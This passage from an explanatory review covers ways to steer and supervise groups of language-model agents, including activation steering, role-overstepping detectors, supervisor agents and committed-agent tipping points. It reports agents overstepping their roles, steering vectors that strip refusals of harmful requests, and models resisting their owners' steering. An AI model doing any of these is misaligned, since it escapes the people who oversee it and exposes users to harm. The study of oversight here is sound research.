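Personas raised the success rate of Qwen3 groups by 20 points (approximate 95 percent interval 7 to 33). Adding the theory-of-mind instruction then lowered it by 13 points, though the interval for that drop runs from about 0 to 26. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. An instruction to think about other agents can therefore improve coordination with one model but keep agents running another from settling on a guess.

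### Coordination can serve the wrong target

Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This suggests that a group's members need to agree to some extent on the goal and contribute to it in different ways. The evidence that the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by increasing synergy is tentative, since the estimated gain is 3.4 percentage points and the interval begins at zero.

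Because the runs differed only in their prompts, the experiment is good evidence that a prompt can change how a group coordinates. It doesn't show that the groups are steerable under the working definition, because they had only one kind of target, matching the hidden number, and GPT-4.1 groups reached it about equally often with every prompt.

The information measures can't fill that gap, because they don't depend on which outcome the steerer wants. If "hits" and "misses" are swapped in the exclusive-or table, the synergy is still 1 bit. Agents that jointly fix prices could score as highly as agents that jointly solve a customer's problem. The guessing game could also test steerability if the experimenter asked some groups to land exactly ten below the hidden number, gave them feedback based on that target, and checked whether the same prompts helped.

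### Steering inside the model

A steerer who can run the model directly can also use activation steering. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) calls these numbers the residual stream. The steerer adds a vector to them without changing the model's parameters.

The steerer first picks a behaviour and collects pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations they produce:

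$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^{+} - h_n^{-}\right), \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations for the $n$th pair at a chosen layer, $h$ is the activation during normal use, and $\tilde h$ is what the next layer receives instead. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used a negative value to make agents less sycophantic in long conversations. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a method from 2023 took the difference between the activations for contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and a 2024 method made the vectors more robust by averaging over many examples.

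A vector from one situation can work in another. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived one from the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share. The researchers then applied it to the trust game, in which an investor hands over money in the hope of getting some back. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money, compared with 43.2 percent with the vector added and 2.8 percent with it reversed. The vector barely changed the answers to three reasoning questions, so it wasn't simply making the model give larger numbers.

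### Keeping agents in their roles

A role assigns an agent part of the work, unlike a persona, which only gives it a character. Agents don't always keep to their roles; a code reviewer, for example, may rewrite a program it was only asked to comment on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this role overstepping in *Mind Your Own Role*. Their method, Dynamic Role Activation Steering, is meant to detect and correct it while the agent is still writing.

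They prepare two things for each role. The first is a role vector, the average difference in activations when the model reads the same subtask with and without the role's instruction. The second is a detector, trained on examples of agents that kept to the role and agents that overstepped. It turns the current activation into a probability of overstepping,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned from the examples and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At every token (a word or part of a word), the software calculates $p$ and changes the activation to

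$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, p\, v.$$

For one model, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.2. The software then adds 0.06 times the role vector when the detector puts the risk at 0.05, and 1.08 times the vector when the risk is 0.9. Since the vector is the average shift that the role instruction causes, adding it at high risk is roughly like repeating the instruction just as the agent begins to ignore it. In an example with a code reviewer, the estimated risk rose before the agent started writing code, which left time to redirect it.

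Yang and colleagues tested the method on ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents with job titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer build software together. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B and worked through 1,200 software requests. The researchers prepared the vectors and detectors on a different set of tasks. They steered only the roles that often overstepped, which in ChatDev were the chief executive, the chief product officer and the code reviewer.

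They compared their method with three others. One adds an example of good and bad role behaviour to the prompt. Another has GPT-4o judge each finished response and makes the agent rewrite any that overstep its role. The third fine-tunes the model on good examples using LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. The table shows the results for ChatDev on the Qwen model and includes a version of steering that always uses the same strength.

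| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality (0 to 1) | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Judge and rewrite | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
| Dynamic steering | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |
| Constant steering | 5.92% | 0.821 | 207 | 22,800 |

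In the other three combinations of system and model, dynamic steering also had the best overall quality and the lowest runtime overhead of the first five methods. Constant steering prevented more overstepping but lowered quality, and it sometimes produced meaningless text when an agent was already keeping to its role. Dynamic steering partly avoids this side effect because it steers mainly when the detector flags a risk.

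GPT-4o also judged which responses in the results counted as overstepping. This should have favoured the method that rewrites responses GPT-4o has rejected, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain why steering did better. The researchers' own labels agreed with GPT-4o's in 96 to 100 percent of cases. But the researchers don't report a comparison with a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the benefit depends on the role vector's direction.

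The quality scores deserve more caution because they don't measure whether a program does what the user asked. Quality is the average of how often programs contain no placeholder code, how often they run, and how similar their code is in meaning to the request, based on a language model's representations of both. The prompt with examples, which requires no access to activations, also achieved 37 to 69 percent of dynamic steering's quality gain, depending on the system and model.

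These results show that steering a few agents can improve the whole team's output. But keeping every agent strictly in its role may not always be best. The best teams in the sepsis task had one coder with permission to change any file, and a detector trained on ordinary role boundaries might have flagged that coder's most useful work as overstepping. To allow such work while still keeping agents in their roles, a steerer would have to write the exception into the coder's role before preparing the vector and detector.

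### Does steering tuned in chat work in agents?

Researchers usually choose a steering vector and its strength in ordinary chat, where the model answers one message. An agent works over several steps, in a more structured format and with tool results in its context. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) tested whether steering still works for agents by giving models the same requests as plain chat and as an agent task. In the agent version, the model alternated between written reasoning and calls to a simple lookup tool.

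In most of these tests, the vector made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Pinto compared the size of the effect in the two settings:

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{agent}}}{\Delta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A $T$ of 1 means that steering changed behaviour equally in chat and in the agent. For Gemma-2-9B, $T$ was 2.00, so the vector removed refusals twice as effectively in the agent. For Yi-1.5-9B, it was only 0.43. Random vectors of the same size served as a control. In three models, including Gemma, the added vector reached the agent's later layers at 83 to 116 percent of its strength in chat, but the models' behaviour changed by different amounts in response.

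A ratio measured at one strength isn't enough to tell what has changed. In an invented example, a vector at low strength removes 20 percent of refusals in chat and 40 percent in an agent, so the ratio $T$ is 2. At high strength it removes 90 and 95 percent, and $T$ falls to about 1.06. The agent may just need a lower strength for the same result. Pinto found that the ratio varied with strength in several cases, and therefore also compared whole dose-response curves. The strength needed for the same effect shifted in one direction in four of five cases and in the other direction in the fifth, though the evidence for the fifth depends on which strengths the analysis includes.

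The cause remains uncertain. Activations were 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting in all five cases, but a difference in scale alone would shift every model the same way. The change appeared before any tool returned a result, which suggests that the format of the agent's prompt caused it. Pinto designed an experiment to change the format while keeping the information the same, but did not run it.

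Other research also suggests that vectors often carry over to new settings but need recalibrating. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction that influences whether a model calls a tool at all. The direction still worked on new tasks and interfaces, although the researchers adjusted its strength for the tests in new subject areas. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier work on steering which tool an agent picks. That work mostly used menus with a single choice, so it provides little evidence about long tasks.

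Steering vectors may be harder to transfer to a different kind of model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a vector used to control cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length. A group of agents that mixes the two kinds of model would probably need a separate vector and steering strength for each.

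All of these tests steer one agent at a time. In a group, members may have different prompts and tools, so the same steering strength could have a weak effect on one and a strong effect on another. Yang and colleagues found that one strength worked for every steered role on a given model, but they had prepared their vectors from work by the same teams on similar tasks. Preparing vectors this way is safer because it calibrates the steering in the setting where the agents will use it.

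### Choosing an input

No experiment covered here compares personas, roles and activation steering on the same group and the same range of targets, but the separate results give some idea of what to expect from each.

| | Instructions and personas | Roles | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The text an agent receives | Control over who does which part of the work | The model's internals while it runs |
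| Cost | Little preparation, but more text to process | Dividing the work and planning handoffs | Labelled examples and calibration for each model |
| Precision | Can express complex goals, but small rewordings may have large effects | Sets boundaries, which agents may overstep | Adjustable in small steps, but only along directions someone has found |
| Typical side effect | Overthinking, or imitation of the wording without the intent | Problems that fall outside everyone's role | Changes in related traits or loss of ability |

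Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which users often lack, but it can need relatively little computing power. To prepare one role, Yang and colleagues used 16.4 gigabytes of memory and about a ninth of the computation that fine-tuning needed. They also ran 2,000 practice tasks to collect examples of overstepping, and switching to a new model would mean repeating much of this work. Examples in a prompt require neither the access nor the preparation, so they are a sensible first attempt.

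Prompts can be a coarse way to make moderate changes. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) had agents choose between safe and risky lotteries. Slight changes in a prompt's wording caused large, unpredictable shifts in the point at which they took the risk, while changing the strength of activation steering moved that point more smoothly. This makes activation steering useful for intermediate targets, which are hard to reach by telling an agent to be "somewhat" cautious.

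However, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) points out that the same strength setting can have very different effects with different vectors. Vectors for separate traits can also overlap, so making a therapy chatbot warmer, for example, may make it more sycophantic too. The paper removes the overlap by placing the vectors at right angles to each other, which mostly separated the two traits in its tests.

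Stronger steering tends to make a model generally less capable. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) links this to changes in which parts of the text the model attends to. Research summarised in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a vector may have no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. The paper's title names a more serious side effect, emergent misalignment. Models can also recover from steering that pulls them off their task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B recovered 3.8 percent of the time while still being steered, and certain prompts made recovery four times as common. This resistance could protect a group against an attacker, but it could also weaken a correction from the owner.

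Side effects may be worse in a group whose members all run on one model. If a steerer adds the same vector to all fifty peers to make them more cooperative, and the vector also makes them more sycophantic, no unaffected member remains to resist the majority. Steering fewer agents would limit this, provided that those agents can make the others more cooperative too.

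## Can a supervising agent keep a group on course while it works?

A steerer can also add an agent that supervises the others, without changing them. The supervisor reads the agents' work as they produce it and steps in when the group goes off course. Shen and colleagues found that such a supervisor did harm in the search team until they trained it, and the training may not have covered everything it needed to learn.

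### Before, during or after the run

By intervening during the run, a supervisor can prevent wasted work and actions that can't be undone. A plan written before the search for the question about the two film directors can't anticipate that a searcher will open a page about the wrong film. The supervisor has the most evidence when it checks the final answer, but by then the team may have wasted a dozen searches, and if an agent has sent an email, rejecting its work won't unsend it. During the run, however, the supervisor has to judge unfinished work, in which a useful detour looks much like a mistake.

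Shen and colleagues compared three kinds of supervision on a single search agent. Without supervision, the agent scored 42.70 out of 100 and took 6.4 turns per question. The supervisor, which ran on a stronger model (Qwen3-8B), either wrote one plan, rejected the final answer up to three times, or intervened about once per question. The researchers then trained each version with the same method.

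| When the supervisor acts | Score change, untrained | Score change, trained | Turns, untrained | Turns, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (planning) | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| After (verification) | −1.1 | +2.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| During (intervention) | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

Trained intervention did best on all seven question sets, and it still did best when answers were scored by a language model instead of by matching words. The comparison is less certain without training, because under the model judge untrained planning gained 2.34 points and untrained intervention only 1.60. Intervening during a run therefore seems best for a supervisor trained to do it, but planning may be as good for an untrained one.

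### A quick judgement and a slow one

In the search team, the supervisor can pass, annotate or return a handoff. Before deciding, it sees the task, the order of the roles, the work already handed over, and the pending handoff with its sender and recipients. If it has already returned this work, it also sees its earlier reasons.

Thinking hard about every handoff would take too long, so the supervisor first makes a cheap judgement. Its prompt asks whether intervening here would strongly influence the final result, and the software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The steering priority is the share that goes to "yes":

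$$v = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.56 and "no" has 0.24, the priority is 0.7. The software then compares it with a threshold $\tau$ that the steerer sets, and intervenes with probability

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(v) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

As before, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In terms of odds, the rule divides the priority's odds by the threshold's odds. A priority of 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. A threshold of 0.5 has odds of 1, so the result is still 2.33, which is a probability of 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 has odds of 9, so the result is about 0.26, which is a probability of about 0.21. By changing the threshold, the steerer can make the same supervisor step in more or less often without retraining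 it.

When the rule triggers an intervention, the same model reasons at length and then writes either a note or a reason for sending the work back. For example, if the verifier has rejected a correct answer about the directors, the supervisor could send the rejection back and point out that the searchers have found a source for both birth years. It can no longer let the work pass without comment, although it could write a note that changes nothing.

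In the single-agent tests, the quick judgement took about 0.3 seconds, while the slow step took about 30 seconds because the model wrote about 1,800 tokens. In the team, the trained supervisor intervened six times on average. If the slow step took as long there, intervening at every handoff would add about three minutes to each question.

### Learning from runs without intervention

To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues return to a point in an earlier run and try four different interventions there. They continue the run twice after each intervention and twice more without one. The average reward of the two unsteered continuations is the baseline, $b$. Each question can have up to six such points, so it can require 60 continuations.

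For the slow step, the training compares each intervention's average reward $R_j$ with the whole set of results, including the baseline:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(U)}{\operatorname{std}(U)}, \qquad U = \{R_1, \dots, R_G, b\}.$$

$G$ is the number of interventions tried, and $A_j$ is the advantage. Training makes interventions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three interventions score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the baseline is 0.4. The four numbers have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.141, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The supervisor therefore learns to write more notes like the first and fewer like the third.

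For the quick judgement, the training uses the average size of the change that intervening made:

$$q = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} |R_j - b|.$$

In the example, $q$ is $(0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3$, or about 0.13. Training compares pairs of points from the same question and teaches the model to give a higher priority to the point with the larger $q$. Because the model learns only an order, a priority of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 percent chance that intervening will help. Shen and colleagues had to adjust the threshold until the supervisor intervened as often as they wanted.

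The vertical bars in the formula mean that harmful changes count as much as helpful ones. Suppose the interventions at another point earn 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, all below the same baseline of 0.4. Here $q$ is about 0.23, so the supervisor learns to treat this point as more urgent than the first, even though every intervention made things worse. Ideally, the slow step would learn to do no damage there. But the intervention that earned 0.3 beat the average of the set, which gives it an advantage of about +0.58, so training would make it more likely even though doing nothing was better.

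Chance can also inflate the priority. If the team gets the answer right half the time from some point, whatever the supervisor does, and the reward is 1 or 0, averages of two continuations will differ by 0.375 on average through luck alone. That is far more than the 0.13 in the first example. The quick judgement may therefore partly learn to recognise points where the outcome is uncertain. This has some use, since steering can't improve a run that is certain to succeed, but a supervisor can't necessarily influence an uncertain outcome.

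A signed comparison avoids the first problem. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Gate*, trained a supervisor for teams with the reward

$$r(a) = c_a - c_0 + \beta(\bar I_a - \bar I_0) - \lambda C(a).$$

Here $c_a$ is the finished task's score after intervention $a$, and $c_0$ is the score of the same run without it. $\bar I$ estimates how much the agents' outputs made the correct answer easier to predict, and $C(a)$ is a fixed penalty for each type of intervention. $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the weights of the last two terms. The supervisor earns 0 for leaving the run alone and less than 0 for an intervention that only makes things worse. This supervisor can also add a new subtask or have an earlier agent redo its work, but it can intervene only once per run.

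### What training did for the team

Shen and colleagues tested the search team with the supervisor intervening at every handoff, and again with the threshold set so that the supervisor intervened about once every four agent actions. The results differ greatly between multi-hop questions, which require several facts, and single-hop questions, which require one.

| Supervisor | Interventions per question | Agent actions per question | Change on 4 multi-hop sets | Change on 3 single-hop sets | Overall change |
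|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| Untrained, about one in four | 3.37 | 13.5 | +1.3 | −4.1 | −1.04 |
| Trained, about one in four | 2.67 | 10.4 | +8.2 | −1.8 | +3.90 |
| Untrained, every handoff | 10.19 | 24.1 | −0.8 | −15.7 | −7.14 |
| Trained, every handoff | 6.00 | 11.9 | +10.6 | −1.6 | +5.34 |

The untrained supervisor hurt performance mostly on single-hop questions. Once a searcher has found the one fact the team needs, a supervisor that must still comment or send the work back is more likely to hurt the result than improve it. Sending work back also adds a handoff each time, which probably explains much of the rise from 9.2 to 24.1 actions.

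Training reduced this damage but didn't eliminate it. When it intervened at every handoff, the trained supervisor lowered the score from 48.7 to 45.2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 46.0 to 43.2 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The overall gain of 5.34 points gives all seven sets equal weight, even though some have 1,000 questions and Bamboogle, where the score rose by 16.3 points, has only 125. Weighting every question equally would reduce the overall gain to about 3.8 points.

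Someone who only wanted answers to these questions would do better to supervise one agent than a team. A single agent with a trained supervisor scored 49.36 with fewer than one intervention per question, while the team's best score was 47.83 with six per question.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from steering. The single-agent supervisor is prompted to name the exact search to run next, and the searcher is prompted to follow the note. A supervisor that does this at every step is almost doing the search itself through a weaker model. Testing Qwen3-8B as the searcher would show how much of the single agent's 17-point gain at the highest intervention frequency came from the better model, but Shen and colleagues didn't run that test. The gain also depends on their training settings, since supervisors trained with other settings did worse when they intervened often.

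However, the supervisor's training carried over to other agents. Without further training, it raised the scores of single agents on three other models by 5.92 to 15.78 points. With an online search engine, it raised the original agent's accuracy from 26.46 to 36.32 percent on Frames, a set of harder research questions, but average accuracy on another set, xBench-DeepSearch, stayed at 49.5 percent.

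All of these tasks involve searching for short answers, and the largest model the supervisor steered had 14 billion parameters. The reward measures how well the answer's words match the reference, and is zero if any turn breaks the required format. It doesn't account for how often the supervisor intervenes or what the agents do along the way. A supervisor that got the right answer by having the searchers copy private records would earn the same reward as one that had them use Wikipedia.

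The *MAS-Gate* experiments covered a wider range of tasks, including household tasks in a simulated home and questions in mathematics and science. Across six benchmarks, the team averaged about 44.6 percent without intervention and 47.87 percent with a trained supervisor, which ran on Qwen3-8B. When either of two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, supervised with only a prompt, the average fell to about 34 percent. In both studies of teams, trained supervisors improved results a little, while untrained ones made them worse. Both of the newer models are lighter versions, so a frontier model might supervise well without training.

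### When interrupting does more harm than good

A supervisor may predict failure accurately and still not prevent it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents with a critic, a small model that predicts partway through a run whether it will fail. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic identified the failing one about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, one of the multi-hop sets above, these interventions made no agent more successful, and the success rate of agents using the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent.

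The reason is that an interruption can rescue a failing run or ruin a good one. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail without interventions, $r$ is the share of those that interventions rescue, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that they ruin, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with household tasks, agents on Qwen3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. Interventions rescued about 12 percent of the failures and ruined about 56 percent of the successes. The threshold is 0.56/0.68, or 82 percent, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. If the agents had failed only half the time and the other rates had stayed the same, interventions would have cost 22 points.

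This also helps explain the search team's results, since the single-hop sets have more good runs that a supervisor can ruin. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring $p$, $r$ and $d$ on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a supervisor on. That is sensible, but when agents succeed 11 percent of the time, 50 tasks yield only five or six successes, so a pilot would have to repeat the tasks to estimate $d$ well.

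Almost all the damage on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Allowing interventions only after step 5 worked about as well as the best version of the critic, though both did worse than no intervention. Even a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have gained just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. But no real supervisor always picks the better result, and running a task twice doubles the cost and isn't possible when the agents have already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

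The low ceiling applies to undoing steps and giving warnings, so it doesn't contradict Shen and colleagues' larger gains. More detailed advice alone didn't produce similar gains. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.7 to 54 percent, still below the 57 percent it scored without interruptions. MiniMax fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. Shen and colleagues' advice may have been useful because they trained on the results of earlier interventions.

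Other systems are designed to interrupt less often. *AgentTether* (2026) averages its scores over recent steps so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention, and then chooses the least disruptive response. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives the supervisor an error budget, which trades false alarms against missed failures. Both approaches can reduce the number of good runs that a supervisor interrupts, but whether an interruption ruins a good run also depends on how the agents react.

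Expert judgment of when to intervene may not be a better standard. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators read the same 56-action programming run, and their agreement on when to interrupt was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047). The result comes from only one run, but it supports training on outcomes instead of on people's opinions of when to step in.

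### Watching for obvious trouble

A supervisor can also wait to intervene until something has plainly gone wrong. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SupervisorAgent, which uses simple rules to look for errors, repetitive behaviour and excessively long tool results. It calls a language model only when it finds one of these problems. The model can approve what the supervised agent is doing, add a hint, replace a tool result with a corrected or shorter version, or start another agent to check the facts.

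The main aim of SupervisorAgent was to save money. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, it cut a team's token use by 29.68 percent, even after counting its own tokens, and the success rate stayed at 50.91 percent. Nearly half of the savings came from shortening long results. Supervision added less than a minute and a half per task.

Whether SupervisorAgent saves tokens depends on what it is compared with. In a smaller test on 30 GAIA tasks that use a lot of tokens, Lin, Chen and colleagues added it to another system, AWorld. With SupervisorAgent, AWorld used 36.54 percent fewer tokens than with its own supervisor, but about 45 percent more than with no supervisor. It also solved 36.67 percent of the tasks, compared with 30 percent with its own supervisor and 23.33 percent with none, so the extra tokens may have been worth it.

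Replacing what an agent sees can also lower its performance. On two other benchmarks, one for programming and one for reading comprehension, scores fell by just over a point. Lin, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to shortening the text too much. They found that agents had been using details that looked like clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that the text continued. An agent that receives only the cleaned-up version cannot tell what is missing.

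SupervisorAgent's rules are poorly suited to catching goal drift, in which each step looks reasonable. For example, a verifier that keeps rejecting a correct answer produces no error message. The repetition might eventually trigger the rules, but the supervisor would still have to work out that the answer was correct.

### What people add, and when they are too slow

The supervisor could also be a person. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets people pause a team of agents, return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue. They tried it on a team of five agents that had wrongly answered two questions, one of which was how many times the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season.

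Six people had 15 minutes to find the errors in each of the two runs, which contained 71 and 90 messages, and they spent about ten of those minutes reading before they edited anything. Eight others then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agent team to the right answer, and two succeeded. Supervising a live run would probably be harder, because these participants had experience with language models and the team waited for them.

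More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific. Both people who succeeded had changed messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. Vasudev and colleagues found that early interventions do the most damage, but the runs edited here had already failed, so there was no success to ruin. With only two successes, this is only weak evidence that editing early helps.

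People often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. The agents' responses vary from run to run, and a late edit may influence them less than everything earlier in the conversation. After several rounds of editing, one person added "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" to a message. Others gave the web agent reasonable multi-step instructions, not knowing that it could carry out only one step at a time. Running the same edit several times would show whether it helps reliably, but few people will do that while a team of agents is waiting.

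A person may contribute knowledge that the agents lack. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested this with simulated users that commented on a team's plan and answered its questions when it got stuck. One simulated user was more capable than the agents, and the other was equally capable but had extra information about the task. Both made the team more accurate on GAIA. The improvement with the equally capable user suggests that a supervisor doesn't have to be smarter than the group to help it, although a language model playing a user is more patient than most people.

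People can also change the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used the same system for three tasks at once, and the researchers adjusted what counted as a correct result when a participant changed the task. A supervisor trained to match a reference answer is not trained to suggest such a change, so if the person asking about the directors realises that they meant the producers, they have to correct the request themselves.

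Whether a person is too slow depends on whether the group can wait. Ten minutes of reading is fine for a team that has paused over a report due tomorrow, but useless when agents hand over work every few seconds or when one person is watching a hundred runs. Epperson and colleagues point out that rewinding can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. The software has to hold such actions until someone approves them, and that person needs a short account of what the agent is about to do instead of all 90 messages.

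## How many agents must be steered to move the rest?

A steerer can also control a few members of a group and rely on the rest to follow. With the fifty peers, this had a lasting effect on the gender question but not on the energy question. De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with two numbers, which they estimated for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

### The pull of the majority and the pull of bias

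Each peer's choice depends on how many of the others support each option and on the model's own leaning. If $m$ is the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone for B) to 1 (everyone for A), the probability that an agent picks A is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\right).$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and at $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. The bias $h$ is positive if the model leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. A bias of 0.1 affects an agent as much as moving the balance of opinion 0.1 closer to A.

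In an invented example with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, an agent that sees an even split picks A about 60 percent of the time. If only ten of the fifty agents support A, so that $m = -0.6$, it picks A about 12 percent of the time. The agent still has a slight preference for A, but the majority's influence outweighs it.

This curve fitted the behaviour of almost every combination of model and question. Physicists use the same curve for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field, so De Marzo and colleagues could use existing results from physics.

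### When a group has two stable states

An agent that picks A with probability $P$ adds $2P - 1$ to the balance of opinion on average, which equals $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. The group therefore stays where it is, on average, when

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m + h)].$$

In the example, this equation has three solutions. At $m \approx 0.97$, about 49 of the 50 agents support A, and at $m \approx -0.93$, about 48 support B. Both states are stable, because the group returns to them after a small disturbance. The third solution, $m \approx -0.20$, is the dividing line between them. If more than about 30 agents support B, its support grows until nearly all of them do. If fewer do, the group moves to A. An even split is not stable, so a steerer who wanted one would have to keep correcting the group.

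The stable state at B exists only if the bias towards A is small enough. As $h$ grows, that state and the dividing line move towards each other until they merge and disappear. When they merge, the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ only touches the line $m$ instead of crossing it, so both have a slope of 1:

$$\beta(1 - m^2) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = -\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

Putting this value back into the equation for a steady group gives the critical bias,

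$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

A group has two stable states if $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias, in either direction, is smaller than $h_c$. For $\beta = 2$, $h_c$ is $0.707 - 0.441 = 0.266$. The example's bias of 0.1 is well below that, so the group can settle on either option.

For the model that De Marzo and colleagues used in both experiments, the bias is below the critical value on the gender question and above it on the energy question. On the energy question, the group has no stable state at B, so committed agents cannot leave it in one, however many there are.

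### The tipping point

Suppose the steerer adds $N_S$ committed agents to $N$ ordinary ones, and let $z = N_S/N$. The ordinary agents now respond to the balance of opinion in the enlarged group, which is

$$M = \frac{m + sz}{1 + z},$$

where $s$ is −1 if the committed agents support B and 1 if they support A. The ordinary agents are steady when $m = \tanh[\beta(M + h)]$. Their current state disappears when the curve again only touches the line, which happens at

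$$z = \beta(1 - m^2) - 1.$$

Solving the two equations together gives the tipping point. To move the example group from A to B, against its bias, $z$ has to reach about 0.284, which is 14.2 committed agents for fifty peers, so the steerer needs 15. Moving the group back to A requires a $z$ of only about 0.109, or six agents.

The group shows little sign that it is about to tip. Just below the threshold, about 40 of the 50 peers still support A. A steerer who tried 10 committed agents and saw most of the group still supporting A could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

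These numbers are for agents that join the group. If the steerer takes over existing members, 12 of the 50 are enough, because each takeover also leaves one fewer ordinary agent to move. Keeping a few agents committed is also far more efficient than a single push without any, which would have to switch more than 30 peers at the same time to get past the dividing line.

The same equations show how the cost of steering depends on bias. In this table, $\beta$ is 2 throughout.

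| Bias towards A ($h$) | Agents added to move 50 peers from A to B | Agents added to move them back to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.3 | No number gives a lasting move | None, because the group returns by itself |

If conformity $\beta$ rises from 2 to 3 while the bias stays at 0.1, the steerer needs about 22 agents instead of 15 to move the group to B, and about 12 to move it back. The critical bias also rises, from 0.266 to 0.434, so the group can get stuck on more questions. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models within a family tend to follow the majority more closely, and they warn that this could put more questions at risk as models improve. That seems right, but by their equations, exploiting each question would also take more committed agents.

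### Why the change lasts

When the 15 committed agents leave, the example group stays at B because each peer still sees a majority for it. The peers on the gender question showed the same hysteresis, or dependence on the past. In the example, the group can remain in either stable state with anywhere from 14 agents committed to B to five committed to A, so two identical groups under the same pressure can hold opposite opinions because one was once pushed harder.

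This makes steering durable, since the retained effect needs no further intervention after the steerer withdraws. The committed agents can leave before the group is unanimous. Once the ordinary agents have passed the dividing line, they will usually finish the move on their own, but waiting a little longer is safer because a few chance choices could carry them back.

Hysteresis also makes a mistake hard to undo. An owner who removes the 15 committed agents still has to add six committed to A to recover the group. A mistaken push toward the model's bias would have taken only six agents, but reversing it would have taken 15.

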